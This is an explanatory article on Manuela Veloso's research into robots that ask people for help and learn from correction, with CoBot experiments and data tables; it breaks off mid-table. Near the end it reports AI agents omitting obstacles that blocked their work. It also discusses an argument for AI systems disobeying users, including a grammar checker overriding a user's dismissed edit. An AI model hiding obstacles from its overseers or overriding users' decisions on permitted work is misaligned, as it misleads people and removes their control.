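# Manuela Veloso's talks on humans and AI living and working together, and on robots that keep learning

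## From robot soccer to robots in office corridors, 1992 to 2010

Manuela Veloso is a Portuguese-born computer scientist who works on robots, planning and machine learning. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1992, joined the faculty and later headed its Machine Learning Department. She co-founded RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, and is a past president of the RoboCup Federation and of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to the University of Notre Dame's *Meet the Speaker* page. In 2018 she moved to the bank JPMorgan Chase to start an AI research group. She announced her departure on 19 February 2026, according to the Risk.net report *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*.

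For about two decades Veloso has argued in keynotes and lectures that robots and AI systems will always lack some abilities, so their designers should build them to recognise what they cannot do and to get help from people. The argument grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon on teams of soccer robots, from the mid-1990s, and on robots that ran errands in university buildings, from 2009.

Both kinds of machine are autonomous robots, which sense, decide and act without a person steering them. In AIhub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026), an interview, Veloso divides this work into perception, which gets information from the world; cognition, which selects actions that achieve the robot's goals; and action, which carries them out. For a delivery robot, these might be measuring the distance to a wall, choosing a corridor and turning the wheels. The robot can fail even when each part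 works well alone. If it has mistaken its position, a good route will take it to the wrong office. This is why Veloso emphasizes joining the three parts. In *What can robots do for us?* (2015), a talk recorded at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2014, she attributed human autonomy to the "seamless integration of our perception, cognition and action" and set the same target for autonomous robots.

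### What robot soccer taught

Veloso recalls in the AIhub interview that many AI researchers in the mid-1990s had turned to the internet and to software that worked on digital information. She wanted a problem that needed physical robots to be autonomous. In Canada, Alan Mackworth and his student Michael Sahota had built a small field where two robot cars played soccer against each other. In Japan, Minoru Asada was teaching a larger robot to push a ball into a goal through reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and reward. Mackworth showed his robots at AAAI's 1994 conference. Peter Stone, a new doctoral student of Veloso's and a serious soccer player, saw the game there and told her he wanted to write his thesis on it.

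A Carnegie Mellon team played in a South Korean competition in 1996 and flew on to a workshop in Japan, where the researchers decided to hold their own contest. They had about seven months to write the rules before the first RoboCup, in Osaka in the summer of 1997. Veloso proposed a ping-pong table as the field for the smallest robots, because people everywhere could get one with the same size and surface. She recalls that about five teams entered that league, eight to ten others brought larger robots, and 80 joined a simulated version online.

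Veloso's group competed in the small-size league for 20 years. A shared vision system uses a camera above the field to send the positions of all the players to a computer, which controls the robots by radio. Perception is much easier because the robots don't have to locate themselves with their own sensors, so teams compete largely on planning and coordination, and they have to do both quickly. In a 2019 lecture described in NYU Tandon's *Modern artificial intelligence*, Veloso explained that the Carnegie Mellon robots predicted a player's possible moves, and where its teammates might go, within 16 milliseconds. At that rate, a team could revise its plan about sixty times a second, much faster than a person can react.

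The program plans with a map of probabilities, which AIhub's *#AAAI2023 invited talk* (2023) describes in its report on the lecture Veloso gave when she received AAAI's Engelmore award. For each position on the field, the program estimates the chance of scoring if the ball goes there, given where teammates and opponents stand. When the map is drawn as a picture, the whitest areas are the most promising places to pass.

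Opposing teams began to counter direct passing by blocking the robots that might receive the ball, so that the robot in possession had no clear line to a teammate. Veloso's group changed its algorithm so that the robot passed into an open space and the receiver moved there to collect the ball. Blocking every teammate was no longer enough, because the robot could now pass to places where nobody was standing yet. The pass depended on the teammate getting there, which was fairly safe to assume because robots on a team share one view of the field and one set of plans.

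According to the NYU Tandon account, Veloso became interested in robots that work with people when she realised that the RoboCup robots interacted very well with one another, but that no human took part. In the early 2000s she also tried to bring people into RoboCup's long-term goal. Hiroaki Kitano, another founder, had set the aim of a robot team that could beat the human World Cup winners. Veloso tried to rephrase it so that robots would play alongside people by 2050.

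Before Stone took up soccer, another of Veloso's students, Karen Haigh, was working on office robots that learned to plan and carry out tasks, so the group's research did not move directly from soccer to offices. The idea of giving people in the offices a part in the robots' work came later.

### Two abstracts, four years apart

In March 2006, AAAI held a symposium at Stanford on lessons from AI research, called "What Went Wrong and Why". Veloso contributed a one-page abstract, *Integrated Intelligence* (Veloso, 2006), subtitled "RobotS Are Here To Stay". The capital S was deliberate, because she meant robots in the plural. Veloso wrote that nothing had gone "wrong", but that new research questions had come up. Physical robots in daily environments challenged AI to integrate perception, cognition and action, both within one robot and across several. She promised to discuss how robots model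 the world and locate themselves in it, and how groups of them coordinate and learn when conditions are uncertain and changing.

The 2006 abstract places robots among people but mentions no role for the people, though an abstract of a few lines leaves out a great deal. Veloso (2010) described such a role in the abstract for *Autonomous Mobile Robots Coexisting with Humans in Indoor Environments*, a talk on 18 August 2010 at ECAI, the European AI conference. She still listed perception, cognition and action as the obstacles that kept mobile robots rare, but she now offered a way around some of them. She called the relationship between robots and humans "symbiotic" and described the two as having "complementary limitations and expertise". Her example was a robot called CoBot, which could guide visitors around an unfamiliar building and could overcome its own limitations by asking people for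 help.

### The CoBot

CoBot is short for "collaborative robot". J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University had already developed the idea of "cobotics", a form of human-machine interaction, in the mid-1990s. Veloso's CoBots were office service robots, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Wheeled Wonder* as "armless laptops on wheels". The base could roll in any direction. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2013), the robot asked questions in a synthesized voice, took answers through a touchscreen and carried items in a basket, and people in the building could book it through a website.

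The robot's jobs were modest. In 2013 slides on the University of North Carolina's robotics site, Veloso listed going to a location, delivering a message, escorting a visitor and moving objects from one place to another. The robot could also provide a mobile video link for someone elsewhere, who would do part of the steering.

Finding its way was harder for a CoBot than for a soccer robot, because no ceiling camera tracked its position. The version Veloso presented in 2010 relied on the building's WiFi. Signal strengths vary from spot to spot, depending on which access points are near. The group recorded these strengths in a map, and the robot estimated its position by comparing its current readings with the map. The building's geometry narrowed the estimate further, since a robot cannot be inside a wall. Later CoBots also used laser range finders and a Kinect, a depth camera made for video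 games. By the time of the Engelmore lecture, Veloso could report that a CoBot located itself well enough to slow down before the floor changed from wood to carpet.

With this method, the first CoBot completed runs lasting hours in two Carnegie Mellon buildings, Wean Hall and the new Gates Hillman Center. A CoBot could plan a route to an office on another floor and drive to the elevator, but it had no arms, so it could not press the button. It also could not open doors or put a parcel in its own basket.

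In *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) treated this as one side of an exchange. Their test case was a visitor who comes to the building, for example for a day of meetings, and does not know the way. The visitor can easily open a door or read its label. The robot can do neither reliably and may not have its exact location, but it plans paths well and has useful information about the building. Rosenthal and colleagues listed and formalised the actions the robot could take with the visitor. They then reported how it navigated with different levels of human help and tested how useful its help was to the visitor. Deciding when a robot should ask for help, and whom it should ask, became a separate research problem over the next few years.

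### When the idea arose

Veloso says the idea of having robots ask for help came to her suddenly. The technology site OODA Loop carries the story in an excerpt from a Washington Post opinion column of 28 September 2023, which RobotShop's discussion page *Robots need people, too* links to. By this account, the group was trying in 2010 to get robots to cross the Carnegie Mellon campus, but something always went wrong, such as a closed door, water on the floor or people in the way. After a year with little progress, Veloso woke at 3 a.m. and concluded, "This is never going to happen." Then she realised that a robot that could not press an elevator button could ask a person to press it. The group renamed the robots CoBots.

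The publications do not fit that chronology. When Rosenthal and colleagues presented their paper in Toronto in May 2010, the robot was already called CoBot and human help was part of a working system. Researchers submit conference papers months ahead, so the idea must date from the start of 2010 at the latest, and probably from 2009. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) write in *CoBots* that the robots were created in 2009. A US National Science Foundation grant record (2010) also lists about $3 million for Carnegie Mellon, starting in August 2010, for research on humans and robots sharing buildings. If there was a year of failures before the night in question, most of it fell before 2010.

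The column is imprecise on other points too. It gives the CoBots' distance as "thousands of miles", while AIhub's report of the 2023 lecture gives just over 1,200 kilometres, or about 750 miles. Veloso may still have woken up at 3 a.m. with the thought, but the column is a poor guide to the year.

Veloso gave a plainer account, much closer to the events, in MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help* in November 2014. She explained that it is very hard to program a robot to understand any speech or grab any object, even if it has arms. She had therefore decided that, to be fully autonomous, the robots had to be in an "asking for help" mode. In this account, asking for help was an engineering decision about problems she did not expect to solve soon. Her mention of arms means that she did not regard it as a stopgap for one poorly equipped machine.

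Silvia Coradeschi, who had been at the 1996 workshop in Japan, and Alessandro Saffiotti were already writing about "symbiotic robotics" in 2006. Veloso's own term, "symbiotic autonomy", describes a robot or AI system that identifies what it cannot do and asks people, other systems or the web for help.

### The talks

Veloso soon used the new vocabulary in the titles of her lectures. In October 2010, seven weeks after ECAI, she gave a talk at Rutgers University with nearly the same abstract, titled "Symbiotic Robot Autonomy" (Veloso, 2010). A year later, she used both titles together for a talk in China (Veloso, 2011, *Symbiotic Robot Autonomy*). Her talks remained about robots through the Carnegie Mellon seminar published in Robohub's *Manuela Veloso* (2017). After she moved to JPMorgan, her titles shifted to human-AI interaction and finance, as in *AI in Finance* (Veloso, 2021). The latest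 talk in the table was for school students and is described in NLCS's *How AI Thinks* (2025).

Two recordings circulate on video sites with little indication of their origin. One is a short talk from the first AI Now symposium, a public event on the social and economic effects of AI. The symposium took place on 7 July at New York University's Skirball Center, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), and the AI Now Institute hosts the videos. The other recording, labelled "AI and Humanity", is part of an oral archive rather than a lecture. Illah Nourbakhsh and Jennifer Keating assembled the archive of 22 AI scholars at Carnegie Mellon, according to Spice's *Leading AI Scholars Featured in New Oral Archive* (2020).

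The table gives the main talks, with most long titles cut at the colon.

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | AAAI Spring Symposium, Stanford | Integrated Intelligence |
| 18 August 2010 | ECAI, Lisbon | Autonomous Mobile Robots Coexisting with Humans in Indoor Environments |
| 5 October 2010 | Rutgers University | Symbiotic Robot Autonomy |
| 15 October 2011 | University of Science and Technology of China | Symbiotic Robot Autonomy |
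| 2012 | Turing Centenary Conference, Manchester | Symbiotic Autonomy |
| 2014 | World Economic Forum, Annual Meeting of the New Champions | What can robots do for us? |
| About 2015 | Grace Hopper Celebration | The Quest for Autonomous Intelligent Robots |
| 7 July 2016 | AI Now symposium, New York University | Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction |
| January 2017 (posted) | Robotics Institute, Carnegie Mellon | Autonomous Intelligent Service Robots |
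| 2019 | NYU Tandon, New York | Towards a Lasting Human-AI Interaction |
| 2021 | ICASSP (signal processing conference) | AI in Finance: Data, Reasoning, and Values |
| 22 February 2022 | AAAI doctoral consortium | AI in Finance: Examples and Discussion |
| February 2023 | AAAI and IAAI conferences, Washington | Experience-Based Insights from AI in Robotics and AI in Finance |
| November 2025 (reported) | North London Collegiate School | How AI Thinks |

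## Robots that ask people for help, 2010 to 2015

Veloso described symbiotic autonomy in almost the same words in *Symbiotic Autonomy*, her talk at the 2012 Turing Centenary Conference in Manchester, and in *Symbiotic Autonomy for Effective Service Robots*, a lecture in Karlsruhe from about the same time. The robot depends on passers-by but is still autonomous because it stays in charge of its task. It finds its own way, works out when it needs help and carries on alone afterwards. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues had contrasted this with systems in which a person directs the robot or takes over some of its decisions. They called the relationship symbiotic because the robot and the person help each other.

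In the Manchester abstract, Veloso sorted the limitations by her three parts of an intelligent system. A CoBot reaches a limit of perception when it loses track of its position or cannot tell which of two elevators has arrived. *Developing The Perfect 'Imperfect' AI System* (Veloso, 2017) adds the example of a person asking whether their keys are in the office. The keys may be there, but the robot can only answer that it sees nothing likely to be keys.

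Limits of cognition include being unable to interpret some requests. One person might tell the robot to go to Manuela's office and another might ask for the department head's office. According to AIhub's report on her 2023 lecture, the robot has to match both requests to the same skill, driving to a particular room. Limits of action, such as the CoBot's lack of arms, are easier to recognise because the designers know about them before the robot sets off.

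### From the request to the email

*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) explains how a CoBot turned a request into a series of actions and questions. For example, someone on the seventh floor who wanted a printout taken to the eighth would book the job on a website, and a scheduler would fit it between the robot's other tasks or offer another time.

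The planner then searches a map of rooms and corridors for the best route, weighing the length of each stretch, whether the robot can manage it alone and how the people nearby feel about the robot passing. It marks a stop for help wherever the robot cannot continue alone. An elevator ride has three such stops, one outside the elevator, one inside it and another inside it on arrival.

Whom the robot asks for help depends on where it is. At the pickup and delivery points, it asks the people there, who usually want the task to succeed. One of them puts the printout in the basket and presses "Done" on the touchscreen. At the elevator, the robot asks whoever is waiting, because they are about to press the buttons anyway. It asks them to press the up button, show it on the screen which elevator is going up, and hold the door. Inside, it asks for the eighth floor and for someone to tell it when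 they get there.

If nobody helps within five minutes, the robot emails the research group its estimated location, the status of the task and the reason it is stuck.

To reduce the number of these questions, Veloso and her co-authors trained a program to read the elevator's floor display through the robot's camera. The robot would then have to ask about the floor only when the reading was too uncertain, though it would still need a person to press the button.

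### When to ask

Rosenthal and colleagues gave each action an estimated probability of success, *p*, and had the robot ask for help when *p* fell below a threshold. If an action requires an arm and the robot has none, *p* is zero, so the robot asks. If the robot may be lost, *p* depends on how uncertain its location is.

For navigation, they derived *p* from how the robot estimated its position. The program keeps many guesses and weights them by how well they fit the sensor readings. It can be uncertain in two ways. The guesses may be widely scattered, which in the experiment meant a spread of more than two metres. They may also imply different next moves, such as turning left or going straight on. In a long corridor, the guesses can be scattered and still imply the same move, since the robot should keep driving wherever it is.

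Rosenthal and colleagues compared four rules for a robot to follow in asking for help on an 818-metre route with twelve meetings. When the robot asked, the visitor tapped its true position on a map.

| The robot asks when | Questions | Seconds spent waiting for answers | Times it recalculated its route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 3,349 |
| The guesses are scattered | 25 | 200 | 64 |
| The guesses disagree on the next move | 38 | 304 | 38 |
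| Either is true | 62 | 496 | 61 |
| Both are true | 8 | 64 | 1,601 |

The robot finished fastest, in 1,653 seconds, when it asked for help only if both kinds of uncertainty were present. It took 1,692 seconds when it asked no questions and 2,015 when either kind was enough to make it ask. Asking more often reduced its uncertainty about its position but slowed it down overall.

The 39-second gain over never asking depends on how quickly visitors answer. The waiting time is exactly eight seconds per question under every rule, so it seems to have been assumed rather than measured. If visitors took 13 seconds to answer, the gain would disappear.

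Five real visitors then followed the robot through a shorter schedule. Four said they would use it again, and the fifth would do so only if it asked fewer questions. Four answers about the number of questions differed from "about right", and all were complaints that the robot asked too many.

### Whom to ask, and where

The visitor was always beside the robot, but a CoBot on an errand might find no one in the elevator lobby to help it. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied whether it should then wait or look for someone in an office.

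An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that each minute there is a 0.2 chance that a willing person comes to the elevator. The average wait is then 1/0.2, or 5 minutes. Suppose also that trying an office takes one minute and that half the offices contain someone willing. The robot will try two offices on average, so it finds help in an average of 2 minutes. Going to the offices is faster, but an office worker has to stop working and walk to the elevator. If that interruption counts as 4 extra minutes, the total for the offices is 6 minutes, and the robot should wait at the elevator. On a quieter floor, where the chance is 0.1 a minute, the average wait is 10 minutes and the robot should go to the offices.

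Rosenthal and Veloso's method uses the same reasoning but considers each office separately. With simpler symbols than theirs, the expected cost of trying an office is:

*T + a × [I + w × (B + h × U + (1 − e) × F) + (1 − w) × N] + (1 − a) × N*

*T* is the cost of getting to the office, and *a* is the chance that somebody is in. *I* is the cost of interrupting them, which rises if they are busy or have helped recently or often. They agree with probability *w*, and *B* is the cost of their walk to the elevator. Someone else may have turned up there in the meantime, with probability *h*, which makes the trip needless and adds a cost *U*. The helper succeeds with probability *e*; otherwise, *F* is the cost of failing and starting again. *N* is the cost of moving on to another office if nobody is in or the person refuses.

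To calculate *N* exactly, the program would have to consider every order in which the robot could visit the offices, which takes too long in a large building. It therefore used a fixed high value for *N* and chose the office that looked best at that moment.

The robot also needed a rule for when to stop waiting. In the invented example, it has no reason to leave after five minutes in which nobody comes, because the expected further wait is still five minutes. Rosenthal and Veloso found the same problem when they modelled arrivals at the elevator as random, because the robot never left. They turned to a standard puzzle about a skier who does not know how many days they will ski. A skier who rents until the rent paid equals the price of new skis, and then buys, never spends more than twice what was necessary. By the same logic, the robot in the example would wait six minutes and then try the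 offices.

In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot using this method found help faster than one that waited indefinitely, but more slowly than one that went straight to the offices. It visited half as many offices as the robot that went straight there on a floor where someone used the elevator about every five minutes, and 20 percent fewer on a floor where someone used it every ten minutes.

### Whether people helped

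The costs in the method came from a web survey of 50 people who had responded to an advertisement for research participants. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 percent would come from anywhere in the building. People disliked needless trips. If nobody else had been at the elevator, 69 percent would help again within eight hours, but only 47 percent would if somebody had. The survey asked about imagined requests, but Rosenthal and Veloso also cite some evidence from real offices. In their earlier study with Anind Dey, *Is Someone in This Office Available to Help Me?* (2012), office workers left their rooms for jobs such as moving chairs out of a robot's way.

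The best record of people's behaviour comes from a two-week trial. Veloso and colleagues ran a CoBot for two hours every weekday on the upper four floors of an office building, and more than a hundred occupants registered to use it. The robot travelled 8.7 kilometres and completed 140 tasks, including 56 spoken messages and 29 deliveries of objects such as mail, snacks and money that people owed each other. Of the 140 tasks, 66 required the elevator. If each ride followed the script, the robot made at least 264 requests at the elevator.

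The tasks took 9 hours and 13 minutes in total. The robot spent 1 hour and 2 minutes of this waiting for help at the elevator, and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for people at the start or end of a task. These two waits took up a quarter of its working time, or one minute per task. It spent another 36 minutes waiting for people to get out of its way. Veloso and her co-authors concluded that people were willing to help, including some who had never booked the robot.

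Rosenthal and Veloso qualify that conclusion. They also report 66 tasks between floors, almost certainly the same runs, with an average wait of one minute. The wait surprised them because they had seen people use the elevator only every five to ten minutes. They found that people had been following the robot around out of curiosity. By the time they tested the new method on the real robot, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the elevator before trying an office. People still helped in the later test, but the results from the first two weeks overstate how quickly they would help in ordinary use.

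Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, modelled each person by the chance that they respond and the chance that a response is correct. For example, someone who responds 70 percent of the time and is right in half of those responses gives useful help in 35 percent of cases. Asking the same person again does not improve the odds as rereading a noisy sensor would, because the person will probably repeat the mistake.

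Their program learned these rates as the robot worked. In a simulation with two helpers, whose true response rates were 70 and 40 percent, it estimated the rates at 67 and 41 percent after 5,000 runs. A real robot could not ask its neighbours that often. Also, if it does not know where it is and nobody answers, it cannot be sure which person to record as not responding.

### A thousand kilometres

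*The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) contains the longest deployment record. Between May 2011 and November 2014, four CoBots covered 1,006.1 kilometres in 3,199 deployments, on 12 floors of two Carnegie Mellon buildings and one at New York University. The deployments were meant to test how reliably the robots kept track of their position. The distance is not a measure of useful work, because the robots drove to random places when they had no errands.

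Operators had to correct a robot's position 222 times, in 196 deployments (about 6 percent of the total). After the group changed the positioning method in early 2014, the average distance between corrections rose from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometres. The thousand kilometres are strong evidence about the robots' navigation but weak evidence about people's patience, because Biswas and Veloso did not count requests to passers-by.

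More than 80 percent of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre, largely because the operator had entered the wrong starting position. Second corrections often followed soon after the first, and Biswas and Veloso thought that even operators found it hard to say exactly where the robot was. A first-time visitor tapping on a map would probably do no better than these operators, who knew the machines.

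### The cost to bystanders

One objection to symbiotic autonomy is that the robot saves time for the person who books it by taking time from others. The visitor in the 2010 experiment benefited from the robot they helped, but a stranger at the elevator may press the buttons for someone else's snack delivery and get nothing in return. The deployment figures include how long the robot waited but not how long people spent helping it, so they do not show how much this matters.

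Veloso and colleagues replied that people at the elevator are already doing what the robot needs, so helping takes little effort, and that the robot can help them another day. This is a fair answer for a few robots in a building where every occupant can book them, but it becomes weaker as the number of robots grows or if the helpers never use the service. Even one robot had already annoyed some people in the building. An occupant once blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and the CoBot stopped and emailed its developers, who later lowered its speed past the occupant's office to reduce the noise.

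Later researchers studied this burden directly. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues used an online study to model when people in an office would help, since a robot annoys people if it asks too often but leaves work undone if it asks too rarely. Their model separates how helpful a person generally is from the circumstances of the request. Robots on city streets have a harder task, because the people there have no connection with them. Yu (2024) identified persuading passers-by to give up their time as a major challenge and tested playful requests as an incentive, which may win more help but still take up the bystander's time.

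### Failures that go unnoticed

The other, more basic objection is that a robot asks for help only if it detects that something is wrong, and its program cannot detect some failures. In her 2017 essay, Veloso wrote that part of an AI system's algorithm has to decide what lies outside its abilities. This requirement is much easier to meet when the robot lacks an arm than when it has a mistaken belief.

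The CoBots did not always detect when something had gone wrong. Their measure of uncertainty depended on how widely their guesses about their position were scattered, so a robot would have had no reason to ask for help if its guesses all clustered in the wrong corridor. When someone pressed "Done", the robot did not check that there was a parcel in its basket. If nobody pressed the button at the end of a task, it recorded the task as complete and moved on.

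The best reply is to add checks that do not rely on the robot's own confidence. The group put markers on the ceiling outside the elevators so that a robot let out on the wrong floor would recognise the mistake and ask for another ride. Similarly, the five-minute limit let the robot report that it was stuck at the elevator without understanding why. But designers can add such checks only for failures they have thought of.

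Language models brought the problem back in a new form. They can plan a robot's actions from an ordinary spoken request, but they can also produce a fluent plan for a request they have misread. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues had a language model list several possible next steps and score each one. For example, if the robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the model might list both. The program discards options that score below a threshold. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person for help. Ren and colleagues set the threshold on sample tasks with known answers, so that the remaining options would include a correct one as often as the user required, such as 85 percent of the time.

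This improves on a threshold chosen by hand, but the guarantee holds only for tasks like the samples. It also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the step it chooses. If its camera has missed the plastic bowl, the model may not detect that there is a choice to ask about.

By 2026, language models were also working as AI agents, software that carries out long tasks by itself, and a related failure had appeared. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. If instructions alone can do this, the models may have detected some of the obstacles without reporting them. A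 CoBot at an elevator, by contrast, sent the email because a fixed rule required it.

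## Robots that learn from people and explain what they did

A robot that asks for help can finish its task, but it will have to ask again next time unless it learns from the answer. In talks and interviews between 2016 and 2019, Veloso described a longer exchange in which people question a robot or AI system, it explains what it did, they correct it, and it learns from the correction.

Her usual example was a CoBot that arrives late. In an interview with The Verge (Brandom, *Humanity and AI will be inseparable*, 2016), she said she wanted to be able to ask it "Why are you late?" or which route it took. She expected the answers to help people understand and trust AI systems, and eventually correct them. Her slides for a January 2017 workshop, *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), list similar questions, such as what happened by the elevator and whether the robot had successfully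 escorted a visitor called Eric.

A month later, Veloso applied the idea to software. Suppose someone asks an AI system to compare cars overnight and wakes up to find that it recommends a panda. They need to ask why it chose a panda and not a Porsche before they can correct or confirm the recommendation. Veloso meant the animal, but Fiat makes a car called the Panda, so the answer might show that the recommendation was sensible.

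Veloso used Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as her example of learning. When she left home, she had to tell it to stop the music, because saying "I'm leaving" had no effect. She wanted to explain once that leaving meant stopping the music, and have it act on that from then on.

Veloso gave a lecture called "Towards a Lasting Human-AI Interaction" near Lisbon in December 2018, according to CMU Portugal (2018), and again in New York in 2019. NYU Tandon reports that in New York she called one question critical for robots like the CoBots: "What did you do when I was not in control?"

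### Learning without forgetting

In continual learning, a system keeps learning after it has come into use, without losing what it learned before. Parisi and Kanan (2019), in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*, explain that the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new information interferes with earlier learning. Neural networks are prone to this because the same internal numbers support many skills. If engineers train a network to recognise the doors in one building and then train it only on doors in another, the second round changes numbers that the first skill depended on. The network may then get worse at recognising the first building's doors.

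Veloso's biographies use a similar phrase, "continuous learning systems". Two of her group's systems largely avoided forgetting by storing what people taught them as separate examples or facts.

### Asking for a demonstration

The first system used learning from demonstration, in which a program learns what to do from examples that a person performs. Usually the teacher decides which examples to give, but in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the program requested examples when it needed them.

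Before each action, the program checks whether the situation is familiar and whether it can choose between actions with enough confidence. To check familiarity, it measures the distance to the most similar situation in its stored demonstrations, and it requests help if this is more than three times the usual distance between neighbouring demonstrations.

The program sets the confidence threshold by holding back some demonstrations, predicting the teacher's action in each, and averaging its confidence in the predictions it got wrong. For example, if it made three mistakes with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. It would act alone at 0.65 and ask for a demonstration at 0.55. The program calculates a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, because some choices are harder than others.

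An average lets some mistakes through. In this example, the program made one of its errors with a confidence of 0.7, and it would act alone in a similar case. Chernova and Veloso therefore also let the teacher correct mistakes. The teacher supplies the right action, and the program links it to the moment when it made the decision. For instance, if the car has come too close to the one in front, the program learns that it should have changed lanes earlier.

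They compared five ways of teaching a simulated car to drive on a busy highway. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour among slower traffic, and its only choices were to stay in its lane, move left or move right. Each method started with the same 300 demonstrations, and the totals include these.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
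|---|---|---|
| The teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The program, with one threshold set by hand | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The program, with calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher, by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The program and the teacher together | 703 | 0% |

With calculated thresholds, the program needed fewer than half as many demonstrations as the teacher chose to give, but it stopped asking for help while the car was still hitting other cars. Only the two methods that included corrections eliminated the collisions.

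Correction alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the teacher had to watch constantly, and the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. In the combined method, the program's requests produced 83 percent of the demonstrations. The teacher's corrections mattered most at the end, when they made up 73 percent of the last hundred demonstrations.

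These results come from a single teacher, who was one of the authors, and from a simulator that paused whenever the program asked a question. A real car on a highway could not stop and wait for an answer.

The program avoided forgetting because it kept every demonstration and retrained on the whole set. This is practical with several hundred examples but takes a lot of computation with a large neural network and years of data. Chernova and Veloso considered the learning complete once the car needed no more help. They suggested keeping the two checks running afterwards so that the system could alert its user to unexpected situations, but left that for further study.

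### Learning what people call a place

In *Learning Environmental Knowledge from Task-Based Human-Robot Dialog*, Kollar, Perera and colleagues (2013) had a CoBot learn from spoken requests. The robot had a map with room numbers but no record of what people called the rooms.

Suppose someone tells a robot to go to the bridge. The robot asks where the bridge is, and the person gives the room number, 7300. The robot asks them to confirm this, then stores the name with the number. If the next person says "Bring me to the bridge", the robot can find the place but hasn't learned the phrase "bring me to". This time it asks only one question, whether it should go there, and it learns the phrase if the person says yes.

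The program counts how often people confirm each match between a phrase and a room. If they have confirmed "the lab" three times for room 7100 and once for room 7200, it gives room 7100 a probability of three quarters. It also stores likely mishearings. If speech recognition turns one request into both "Christina's office" and "Kristina's office", the robot links both names to the room once the person confirms it.

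In the experiment, nine people each told the robot to go to six places marked on a map, using whatever words they liked. The robot started with no stored names and kept what it learned from one person to the next. Over the 54 instructions, it asked half as many questions as a simpler system that always asked for the action and the room number.

Most of the early savings came from verbs. People used only three expressions for going somewhere, so the robot soon stopped asking about them. They used many more names for places, and with those the robot did better than the simpler system only once it reached the seventh person. By the end, it had learned a suitable name for five of the six places. The test was favourable because nine people asked for the same six places, and a whole building would have many more names to learn.

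The counts protect old knowledge but can also make it hard to replace. If Christina moved to another office after ten people had confirmed the old one, the first correction would not outweigh those ten confirmations. A robot that learns for years needs some way to discard facts that are no longer true.

The same method could handle Veloso's Alexa example, since someone also has to match the phrase "I'm leaving" to an action the system can already perform.

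### What robots now learn on the job

The simulated car and the CoBot learned when to use actions that their programmers had already written. Newer robots also learn the movements themselves. In November 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published Recap, a training method that combines demonstrations, the robot's attempts, and corrections from people who take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. A second model estimates whether each action brought the robot closer to finishing the task, and the training favours the actions that did.

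Robots trained this way made espresso, folded laundry in homes and assembled cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

This is good evidence for Veloso's claim that robots can improve through practice and correction. However, it isn't full continual learning, because the company collected the robots' experience and retrained the model in rounds, rather than having the robots learn while they worked. People also still had to judge which attempts had succeeded.

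### When the person is wrong

Learning from correction works best when the person knows better than the system, because a system that accepts every correction will also learn people's mistakes. Chernova and Veloso acknowledge that their program's performance depends on the quality of the teacher's demonstrations.

The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky argues that a good artificial teammate must sometimes refuse an instruction. The model for this is the guide dog, which is trained to stay put if its handler tells it to cross the road in front of a car. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) applies this idea to robots and software, using a five-step procedure from Mirsky's earlier work with Peter Stone, Veloso's former student.

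A guide robot following this procedure would start with a standing goal of keeping its handler safe. It would then interpret the current instruction, such as to turn left, and infer the handler's plan for the rest of the journey. Next it would check the plan against its goals, because a safe left turn might still lead to a crossing that the handler cannot manage. Finally, it would suggest another route, ask what the handler wants or, if necessary, refuse. Unlike a CoBot asking for help with a task it cannot do, this robot would be objecting to an instruction it could carry out but shouldn't.

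A system can be wrong about when its judgment is better than a person's. The simulated car was confident enough to act alone while it was still hitting other cars. If its program had let it reject corrections because of that confidence, it would have kept making the same mistakes. A refusal is easier to justify when separate evidence supports it, such as a sensor detecting an approaching car.

One of Mirsky's own examples is hard to defend on these grounds. A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may be a lawyer who chose the wording deliberately, and the program has no independent way to check this.

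Mirsky does propose limits. Researchers should begin with settings in which people and the system share goals, and they should clearly define where the system may act on its own. Human designers should keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people could get around a system's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. With these limits, Mirsky's argument is compatible with most of what Veloso proposed. People can still correct the system, but it may object first and must explain why.

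### A robot's account of its route

Veloso's group used the term "verbalization" for a robot's ordinary-language account of its own experience. In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso gave the listener three ways to adjust the account.

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
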